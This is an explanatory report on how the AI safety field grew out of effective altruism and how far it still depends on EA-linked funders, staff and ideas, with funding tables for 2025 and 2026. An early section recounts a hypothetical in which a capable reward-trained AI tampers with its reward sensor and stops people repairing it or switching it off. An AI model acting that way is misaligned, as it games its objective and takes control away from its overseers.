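# Has the AI safety field become independent of effective altruism? The evidence

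## How effective altruism and AI safety became connected

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good with their money and careers. It formed between about 2009 and 2012 and first became known to the public for its advice on giving to the world's poor. The artificial intelligence (AI) safety field consists of the people and organisations working mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Worry about AI is older than EA, and many people who share it have no interest in the movement. But from about 2015, EA donors funded much of the early work on AI safety, and EA members did much of it.

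### The movement and its founding bodies

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found EA, wrote its standard definition in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). He defines EA as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of resources can do the most good, and acting on the findings. "Good" means, as a working assumption, wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition doesn't require people to give away any particular share of their income, and it names no cause. Someone who accepts it might pay for malaria nets, campaign against cages for hens or study AI.

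Most of the founding bodies came out of Oxford. In November 2009 MacAskill, the philosopher Toby Ord and Bernadette Young, a doctor in training, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The two groups wanted to hire staff and needed an umbrella charity to do so. That December seventeen people voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The founders had not planned to use the name in public, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement.

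Two further ideas connect this movement to AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage so drastic that humanity loses most of its future potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, because far more people may live in it than are alive now. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, including that of future people, then even a small reduction in the chance of extinction can look better than almost anything else a donor could fund. In a 2003 paper that influenced many EA members, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described how enormous the number of future lives could be. People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism, since a catastrophe within a few decades would also kill people alive today.

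### What AI safety work consists of

Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), illustrated the technical worry with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, treating the score as its reward. A much more capable system of the same kind, acting in the real world, could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and keeping anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set, but not in the way they wanted. The behavior might never appear in testing, because the system would need real-world access to carry it out.

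Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), to find out what happens inside a trained model (interpretability), to test models for dangerous abilities (evaluation), and to prevent damage even from a model with bad goals (control). Other people in the field study policy, forecast AI progress, campaign for new laws, or run the courses, fellowships and conferences that bring people in (field-building). People in the field work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, small nonprofit research groups, universities, think tanks and, since 2023, government institutes. Philanthropists pay for much of the work outside companies and governments.

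### Concern about AI before and inside EA

Organised work on AI safety began almost a decade before Giving What We Can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, started in 2000 under another name, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. The rationalist community, which grew from the writing of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong, discussed the dangers of AI throughout those years. EA adopted the concern from these groups and shared many members with them. MIRI staff attended the first EA Summit in 2013. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk), according to the EA Forum. MIRI came fourth among the charities in that survey, behind three that work on global health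 and poverty.

People disagree about how central AI was in those first years. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that EA's leaders cared most about AI from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. Her evidence is mostly old forum posts. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, relieving poverty "is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation", though he added that saving a life in a poor country was still good. A year earlier an influential member had recommended talking about "lives saved" in public and letting committed members hear about existential risk.

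The posts show that some leading members ranked existential risk above poverty by 2011 or 2012. They are weaker evidence of a common plan, because a hostile critic chose them and the person who later directed the most money to AI safety was then a sceptic.

### Open Philanthropy turns to AI

That person was Karnofsky, who had founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. GiveWell researches charities and recommends the ones with the best evidence behind them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and went to GiveWell for advice. The two organisations began a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities in any field. They renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy.

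Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the money through Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes and recommended grants, and GiveWell continued to rate charities for the general public. In 2019, MacAskill described Good Ventures as "committed to effective altruist principles", with potential assets of $14 billion and grants of more than $200 million a year.

Karnofsky first encountered the argument about AI in 2007 and thought parts of it made no sense. He recalled in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his main objection was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, and he guessed that the experts had good reasons not to be. He changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers, watching the reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit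 concerned with powerful technologies. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. In his view, the little attention the problem had received came largely, but not only, from people in EA.

The first money followed in 2015, when Open Philanthropy co-funded a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute. It contributed less than Elon Musk, who had given the institute $10 million for the purpose, as Open Philanthropy noted in an early review of the subject. Musk spoke at an EA conference that year but did not join the movement, so even at the start the largest single gift came from a donor outside EA.

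In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. His case used the three tests it applied to every cause. On importance, he put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within twenty years. On neglectedness, the largest private funder of AI safety he knew of was Musk, whose attention had moved to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, but he now thought researchers could do useful technical work without waiting for more advanced systems.

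Karnofsky also wrote that only a few organisations worked on reducing the risk, that most of them had connections to the EA community, and that their staff overlapped very little with experienced researchers in mainstream machine learning. He had a stake in the field but was well placed to observe it, and he recognised that his closest advisers and the EA community might form an "echo chamber" that inflated the importance of the cause. To test his views, he asked 35 AI researchers outside his circle to talk with him, and 25 did. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of scepticism declined to talk.

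By that September, Karnofsky was calling the EA community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". The community supplied critics, collaborators and good job candidates.

### Career advice sends people into the field

Early EA encouraged "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. From around 2015 the central organisations played this down. Moskovitz, and later the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, committed to donating, so money seemed plentiful, but the movement lacked people who could work on the problems directly. The EA Forum history suggests that AI safety fitted the new advice especially well because it had a small funding gap and a large need for technical talent. By 2016, according to Techdirt, 80,000 Hours was calling the existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.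 Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the same donors paid for the advice and for many of the jobs it led to.

In its first years of AI grantmaking, Coefficient Giving mainly supported talent pipelines and young research centres, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project started with a cohort of five fellows and became MATS, a fellowship programme that now takes about a hundred people at a time.

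The movement's priorities shifted more slowly than this history might suggest. In a 2019 survey, 22% of EA members said they had switched their focus to the long-term future or existential risk since joining, and in 2022 about a third of EA funding went to those causes, according to the EA Forum. AI was only one of several causes within EA, but EA was the small AI safety field's main source of recruits and steady money.

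### Governments and the public arrive

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That same month, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and EA lost one of its largest donors. During 2023 the risks of AI became an ordinary political issue. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders, many of them with no tie to EA, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2016 Karnofsky had mentioned government funders only to say that they seemed to work under heavy constraints. Now the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded a state institute to test advanced models, and the United States soon set up its own.

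### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said this was because it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history and now wanted to advise many donors (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It turned its programmes, including the one on AI, into funds that other philanthropists can join. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) claims credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. Neither text contains the words "effective altruism".

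The older ties remain in place. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Moskovitz and Tuna supplied roughly four-fifths. According to GiveWell's updated page on the relationship between the two organisations (2017), each has its own staff, money and governing body, but Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient's. As of November 2026, Coefficient still had an open call for programmes and events on effective altruism, listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

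### The field in 2026

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, also tracks how much funders give to AI safety. The amounts in its table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are imprecise because some money appears twice, some funders have no figure for 2025, and the $1 billion entered for Coefficient Giving in 2026 is its budget for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Still, funding is clearly rising. Coefficient Giving's own accounts show that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The second-largest entry for 2026, at $250 million, belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. However, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the rising prominence of AI had not yet brought in much safety funding from newly converted donors.

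Many people and organisations in this larger and richer field no longer use the EA name, which the FTX fraud damaged and which came under political attack in 2026. But an organisation can drop the name and keep the same donors, advisers and staff, so the declining use of the name alone does not show whether AI safety has become independent of EA.

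## What independence would mean, and who says it has happened

Arguments about whether AI safety has become independent of EA often conflate where the work came from, what keeps it going and what its people call themselves. The field's origins can't change. The MATS fellowship, for example, will always have begun with a grant from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. An organisation still depends on EA if it would shrink or change if its EA-linked supporters withdrew today.

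An organization that began with effective altruist funding may no longer depend on it. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Herb Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026), but OpenAI is now one of the world's largest AI companies and would be little affected by losing that sum. Dropping the effective altruist label doesn't establish independence either, since the same donors and staff can remain.

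### Four tests of dependence

The field is financially independent of EA to the extent that its work would still exist, say, two years after every EA-linked donor stopped giving. Those donors' share of an organisation's budget is only a starting point for estimating this. It can understate their importance if other donors give only to projects they have vetted, or overstate it if others have held back because the organisation seemed to have enough money.

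A field can also change its donors and still choose its directors from EA networks, so the test for leadership is whether boards recruit directors from outside those networks. The evidence is where the directors worked before and who sits on the boards. Interpreting it takes some judgement, because a director who went to a few student EA meetings fifteen years ago has weaker ties to EA than one who came from the Centre for Effective Altruism last year.

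For newcomers, independence would mean entering the field by routes that don't pass through EA. Someone's motives can be independent of EA even when their route isn't. A student who cares only about AI and knows nothing of EA may still enter the field through a course that EA donors pay for, and that course might close if the donors left.

Independence of ideas is the hardest kind to test. One test is whether someone who rejects EA could hold the field's main beliefs. In one sense they plainly could, since many people who fear AI have no interest in EA. But a field might pass that test and still fail a stricter one, which is whether people without EA's habits of thought would have picked the same problems and ranked them in the same order.

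The results can conflict. An organisation could get all its funding from government, hire all its managers from EA groups and teach ideas that any engineer would accept.

### What "EA-linked" covers

Each of these tests depends on which organisations count as EA-linked, and people use the term in narrower and wider senses. In the narrow sense, an organisation is EA-linked if it calls itself EA or is run by one that does. The middle sense adds organisations that grew out of EA ones or whose main donors or founders publicly adopted EA. The broad sense also includes any organisation that shares staff, advisers or grant processes with those in the middle sense. It has to stop after that one step. Otherwise, once a government office hired one researcher from an EA-funded charity, every office that shared staff with it would also count as EA-linked, and the term would soon cover most of the AI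 industry.

The Larkfield Institute, an invented example, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its founder once ran a student EA group and has said publicly that EA shaped her choice of career. Most of her twenty staff dislike the EA label and don't use it. Of the $10 million Larkfield spends each year, $1 million comes from a grant fund with "effective altruism" in its name, $4 million from Coefficient Giving, $2 million from a family foundation that relies on Coefficient's assessments of applicants, and $3 million from a government contract.

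| Sense of "EA-linked" | Does Larkfield itself count? | EA-linked share of its budget | If that money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No | 10% | Larkfield trims its costs |
| Middle | Yes, through its founder | 50% | Larkfield drops about half its work |
| Broad | Yes | 70% | Larkfield keeps only the government contract |

Larkfield is the same in every row, but a reader could call it independent based on the first row and dependent based on the last. The staff's dislike of the label doesn't affect any of the figures.

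Each sense also distorts the picture differently. The narrow sense misses organisations that have stopped using the name, including Coefficient Giving. The middle sense mixes origin with dependence. If the government took over Larkfield's whole budget, Larkfield would still count because of its founder, even though it would no longer need any money from EA donors. The broad sense treats a shared adviser as though the adviser made the decisions. The middle sense is usually the most informative for questions about money, provided the writer also says how the answer changes under the other two.

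### The case that AI safety has left

In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026) makes the plainest claim that the separation is under way: "In practice, AI safety is becoming a separate movement." Olvera discovered EA while she was a diplomat in west Africa and attended its 2017 conference in California. She writes that AI safety grew large and well funded as AI improved, and that it built its own "pipelines" for bringing people in. She says many of these recruits join because they worry about AI, not because of EA.

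Her best evidence is that the work is ordinary. Most people she knows in the field work on computer chips, cybersecurity, nuclear risk or export control enforcement, or they log AI failures and study how models break. Someone can do any of these jobs well without an opinion on how to weigh preventing malaria against preventing human extinction. Many of these people would rather not be called "AI safety", let alone EA.

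Olvera makes a good case for independence on newcomers and a fair one on ideas, although it rests on her own acquaintances. Her account of funding points the other way, because she says this kind of narrow research makes up much of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking. She wrote the piece to defend EA while officials were attacking it over AI, so she had a reason to play down its connection to AI safety. She used the word "becoming", which leaves open how far the process has gone.

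Some of the change comes from people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The best argument for dropping the label is practical. On this view, EA has done its job by helping them find the problem early, and solving it will take political allies and large numbers of recruits, whom a small movement with unusual moral views would put off.

Some committed EA members, writing on the movement's forum, regret the change. They accept that nobody has to advertise where an idea came from. But they fear that people who stop comparing causes will forget why they chose AI safety, and will start to treat influence, or a job in the field, as the goal. "AI safety" is also a loose phrase that can cover copyright disputes and faulty self-driving cars as well as human extinction. After a few years of hiring widely, an organisation's staff may care more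 about the first two.

If the worried members are right about the recruits, the field is changing in more than name. A field full of people who have never thought about EA's central question would be intellectually independent of EA, even if EA donors still funded it.

### Two fields that should grow apart

Three years before Olvera wrote, Tom Barnes recommended a separation rather than reporting one. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), he suggested, while saying he was very uncertain, that EA and AI safety should "grow into new fields rather than into eachother". AI safety would expand among AI and machine learning researchers, while EA would expand in other causes and as a movement concerned with its own general question. Ideally, EA would have the same relationship to AI safety as it has to global health or animal welfare.

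Global health is an example of a field that is independent of EA. In the discussion under Barnes's post, one commenter estimated that EA had spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world's development assistance for health alone came to nearly $70 billion, so EA's share was well under 1%. A person can spend a whole career fighting malaria without meeting an effective altruist, and if EA vanished, the field would lose some good programmes but carry on. Global health also existed long before EA, while AI safety "grew up inside EA", as another commenter put it. That commenter expected AI safety to form its own ecosystem in time, and compared EA to a university whose students graduate and leave.

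The commenters gave reasons on both sides of the split. One thought AI safety had probably missed chances to grow because it lacked a separate identity, and recalled meeting someone at EA's 2023 London conference who had completed an AI safety fellowship but hadn't realised that the conference covered AI safety. This is one person, but it means that by 2023 people could already enter the field without noticing EA. Another commenter observed that many "EA" AI safety people don't accept cause neutrality, the principle of choosing a cause only by how much good they can do by working on it, and simply want to prevent a disaster they expect soon.

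One commenter argued that because Open Philanthropy paid for so much AI work, EA members who were struggling to find jobs might switch to AI out of need rather than conviction. If that happened often, a count of people entering the field would overstate how many would stay without the money.

### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill agrees that AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum. He argued in 2025 that EA should respond by taking up other neglected questions about a world with very capable AI, such as whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration and how to stop a small group from seizing power with AI's help. He doesn't want EA to fade away or retreat to global health and animal welfare.

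His proposal is strong because it applies EA's old test of neglectedness to EA's own success. AI safety has fellowships, well-paid jobs and a supply of recruits, while these other areas have almost none of these. They also suit people willing to follow a strange argument and then change their minds. The proposal is a plan for EA, and it makes sense only if AI safety can manage with less of EA's attention.

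But MacAskill thinks AI safety still needs people from EA. He also argued that people with an EA outlook tend to achieve more in the field than technical researchers without one, because they look at the whole problem and notice the parts that nobody is working on. If he is right, the field could have many other funders and still depend on EA for some of its most useful leaders. As a founder of EA, he has obvious reasons to believe this, and the claim would be hard to check because there is no agreed measure of a safety researcher's impact.

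### One formation under several names

In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao thinks it is a mistake to look for separate movements. Rao has blogged alongside the rationalist community since about 2007 and has many friends in it. He describes a single "EA formation" that runs through philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He says its edges are so porous that arguments about membership soon become scholastic. For him, what matters is who "has been formed by a recognizable complex of ideas and methods" and acts on them.

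People who learn a way of reasoning together keep using it after they change employers or stop using the effective altruism name. In Rao's account, members of the formation are good at expressing doubt within a model, such as by lowering their confidence from 80% to 60%. They are much worse at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about what has value, which futures matter and who should set the priorities. If those assumptions determine which AI risks receive attention, a new name or even a new donor would not change how the field chooses its priorities.

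An older theory of the same type is known as "TESCREAL", an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023. Dhruv Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that the letters stand for seven philosophies, including transhumanism, rationalism, EA and longtermism, which Torres and Gebru regard as overlapping subcultures with common roots.

Hardly anything could count against Rao's view. A researcher who came from an ordinary computer science department, draws a government salary and dislikes EA may still belong by his standard if they estimate the probability of catastrophe the way people in the formation do. His definition also counts the rationalists as part of EA, although their community is older. His argument works better as a demanding version of the test for ideas than as a verdict on all four tests. Olvera and Rao could both be right if people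 now join the field for their own reasons and then learn to think about AI in ways that EA and the rationalists developed.

### The political attacks of 2026

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, accused Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He made the accusation in a public post, which the EA Forum reproduced under the title *Department of War*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), months of negotiation had stalled over two uses of Claude that the company wanted to exclude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

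A wider campaign began in mid-September, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and on 16 September an account linked to the department added that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

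The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, according to Maria Curi and Marc Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in animal welfare. The adviser also named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the people who built the EA network.

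Other critics used the term just as broadly, though some attacked EA as a threat to the AI industry and others as the industry's own ideology. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Justin Wang, 2026), a student newspaper article, described a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite took up EA because it justified their wealth and power.

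None of this is strong evidence of dependence, because the officials had reason to use the label whether or not it was accurate. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the attacks as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turns into law. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks the field is equally likely to be dependent or independent, and expects officials to attack it as EA with 90% probability if it is dependent and 80% if it is not. Hearing the attack should raise the observer's probability of dependence from 50% to only about 53%.

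Critics also applied the label to positions that had little to do with the movement. Many people who have never heard of EA object to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Elon Musk, who never joined the movement, called for a slower pace in September, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Even an accurate account of who founded which organisation would show only the organisations' origins. The facts cited in these attacks, such as a grant or a board seat, deserve checking one by one, and they count for as much as they would if a supporter of EA had reported them.

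### What denials are worth

Anthropic's leaders have been distancing themselves from EA for some time. Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member, according to Curi and Caputo. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired*, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

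An EA Forum post from that year, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, contrasted these remarks with the family and professional ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which would mean he joined in its first year. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025.

The denials may be sincere. Someone can promise a tenth of their income to charity, marry a founder of Open Philanthropy and still not think of themselves as part of a movement. But people at Anthropic would have had good reasons to say the same thing even if it were untrue. The FTX fraud had disgraced EA's name, and by September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while the president's allies attacked it over EA. More importantly, the Amodeis were answering a question about whether they identify with EA.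 Their answer doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety research would continue without EA-linked money and recruits.

EA's supporters also have an interest in the answer. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire EA, replied to the attacks partly by praising the movement's members for working on AI safety before ChatGPT. He also credited them with inspiring AI company leaders to call for a slower pace. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more careful. He said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has received much more money for years.

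The EA members who regret that their colleagues are leaving for "AI safety" would prefer the two to stay together. Their reports of a separation deserve more weight than Anthropic's because they go against what the members want to be true. However, these members saw people's loyalties change and had no special knowledge of who was paying the salaries.

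## The share of AI safety philanthropy that comes from EA-linked funders

Grant records are better evidence of who funds AI safety than members' impressions. In 2025, about 88% of the money in Manifund's table of AI safety funders came from organisations that are EA-linked in the middle sense. This sense includes organisations that use the EA name and those with EA origins, founders or main donors. Their share is expected to fall to about 71% in 2026. Their giving would more than double, but other funding would grow even faster.

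### Estimates from 2014 to 2024

The early estimates show the size of the field much better than they show the EA share of it. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it spent by the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme and together spent about $6.6 million.

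The author counted money when a group spent it, not when a donor promised it, and assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year. The figures aren't broken down by donor, so nobody can calculate an EA share from them. But the author credited much of the growth in small technical projects in 2016 to the Future of Life Institute's grants, which Musk had largely paid for.

80,000 Hours put total AI safety philanthropy in 2019 at about $40 million. The figure comes from a breakdown of EA spending by cause, so it excludes other donors.

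The first estimate that allows a rough share comes from Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023, updated January 2025). McAleese searched the main funders' grant databases for work on risks from advanced AI, leaving out nearer-term concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs. His total for 2024 was $111 million. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) gave $63.6 million of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was part of EA Funds, the EA movement's own grantmaking body, gave $4 million.

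On those figures, the middle share for 2024 was 61%. McAleese's total includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and about $13 million from funds that AI companies had set up, but Manifund's table leaves out both kinds of money. Excluding that money from McAleese's total raises the middle share by 16 percentage points, to 77%.

| Year | Total | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
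| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by groups working on existential risk from AI |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a loose forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Money from EA only |
| 2024 | $111 million | Grants, including some from government and AI companies |
| 2025 | $566 million | Giving by the larger philanthropic funders |
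| 2026 | $1.85 billion | The same, partly forecast |

The fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 overstates the growth. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving said it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. Its comparable figure for 2025 was $351 million, so by its own count its giving roughly doubled. The 2024 figure is more than two and a half times the amount McAleese found, presumably because it covers more kinds of work and includes some grants missing from the public database.

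### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened that February, and McAleese estimates that it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. SFF spent about $7 million on AI safety that whole year. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University.

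FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and the fund closed the same month. Many organisations had to return money they had received since mid-August. McAleese left out grants made after 1 August for this reason, but his $32 million estimate may still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants.

Bankman-Fried publicly supported EA, so his fund was EA-linked in the middle sense. While it lasted, it reduced AI safety's dependence on Open Philanthropy but not on EA.

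FTX's collapse is the closest there is to a test of what happens when a major EA-linked donor disappears. People planning work on the long-term future lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was about $450,000 a month short of funds, partly because Open Philanthropy had changed how it supported the fund. Two new grant programmes with little money to give received about 500 and 600 applications. Yet Open Philanthropy still gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose to about $30 million.

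The field survived the loss with help from other funders that were EA-linked in the middle or broad sense. The episode is good evidence that AI safety could survive losing one EA-linked donor, but weak evidence about what would happen if they all left.

### The share in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's table listed thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Deciding which of them are EA-linked takes some judgement. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* pointed out that being an EA funder "is not binary", because many kinds of donors support the charities that EA members favour.

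Only the LTFF and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it in August 2026, are EA-linked in the narrow sense. The middle sense adds Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and BlueDot Impact. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, were both founded by people from the EA movement. BlueDot is a training organisation that started making grants on a large scale in 2026, after Coefficient had given it $25.6 million.

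The broad sense adds four funders that share donors, staff or applicants with these: SFF; Manifund itself; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps; and Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round whose backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF. Whether Tallinn's money should count as EA money or as money from the older rationalist community is a separate question.

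| Funder | Narrowest sense in which it is EA-linked | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF and Transformative AI Fund | Narrow | 1.2 | 4 |
| Coefficient Giving | Middle | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Middle | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Middle | 30 | 100 |
| BlueDot Impact | Middle | 0 | 11 |
| SFF | Broad | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Broad | 0 | 45 |
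| AISTOF | Broad | 15 | 40 |
| Manifund | Broad | 6 | 8 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unclear | No figure | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0 | 250 |
| Schmidt Sciences | None | 10 | 20 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | None | No figure | 10 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Each share is the sum of the qualifying rows divided by the total. For the middle sense in 2025, the qualifying rows add up to $500.2 million (1.2 + 409 + 60 + 30), which is 88% of the $566.2 million total.

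| Sense of "EA-linked" | Share, 2025 | Share, 2026 | Money left without these funders, 2025 | Money left without these funders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.2% | 0.2% | $565 million | $1,848 million |
| Middle | 88% | 71% | $66 million | $537 million |
| Broad | 98% | 79% | $10 million | $380 million |

Funders that use the EA name provide only a small share of AI safety philanthropy, so counting them alone makes the field look almost completely independent. Their funding has also shrunk. The LTFF gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. According to *Closing the LTFF*, it stopped taking applications when its managers decided to step back. Giving What We Can had relied on the LTFF and a Longview fund to decide where its members' donations for reducing catastrophic risks should go, but its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says both are closing.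 Small donors therefore have fewer established ways to support AI safety through explicitly EA funds, while the large EA-linked funders are giving more than ever.

The broad sense, by contrast, can include too many funders. Schmidt Sciences, the only funder outside it in 2025, takes advice on AI safety from Ajeya Cotra, who was Open Philanthropy's main grantmaker for technical AI safety in 2023. If that tie counts, the broad share for 2025 becomes 100%. Because one adviser can make that difference, the broad share isn't much use for judging whether the field depends on EA.

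If every funder that is EA-linked in the middle sense had withdrawn in 2025, about $66 million would have remained, and most of the field's nonprofits would have had to close or shrink drastically. If they all withdrew in 2026, about $537 million would remain, nearly as much as all the funders in the table gave in 2025. But much of this money could not easily replace the lost funding. Almost half would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no way for AI safety groups to apply, and groups that campaign to regulate OpenAI would be unlikely to accept its money.

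### Two entries explain most of the fall

The OpenAI Foundation accounts for most of the drop in the middle share. Without its $250 million, the share for 2026 would be 82%. Without the Astralis Foundation as well, it would be just under 88%, about the same as in 2025.

Both figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. The $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, some of which fall outside this comparison's definition of AI safety. If half of the money fell outside that definition, the middle share would be 76%.

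The figure for Astralis comes from an August job advertisement, in which the foundation said it had raised more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by year-end. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. It looks more independent than most of the other sources in the table.

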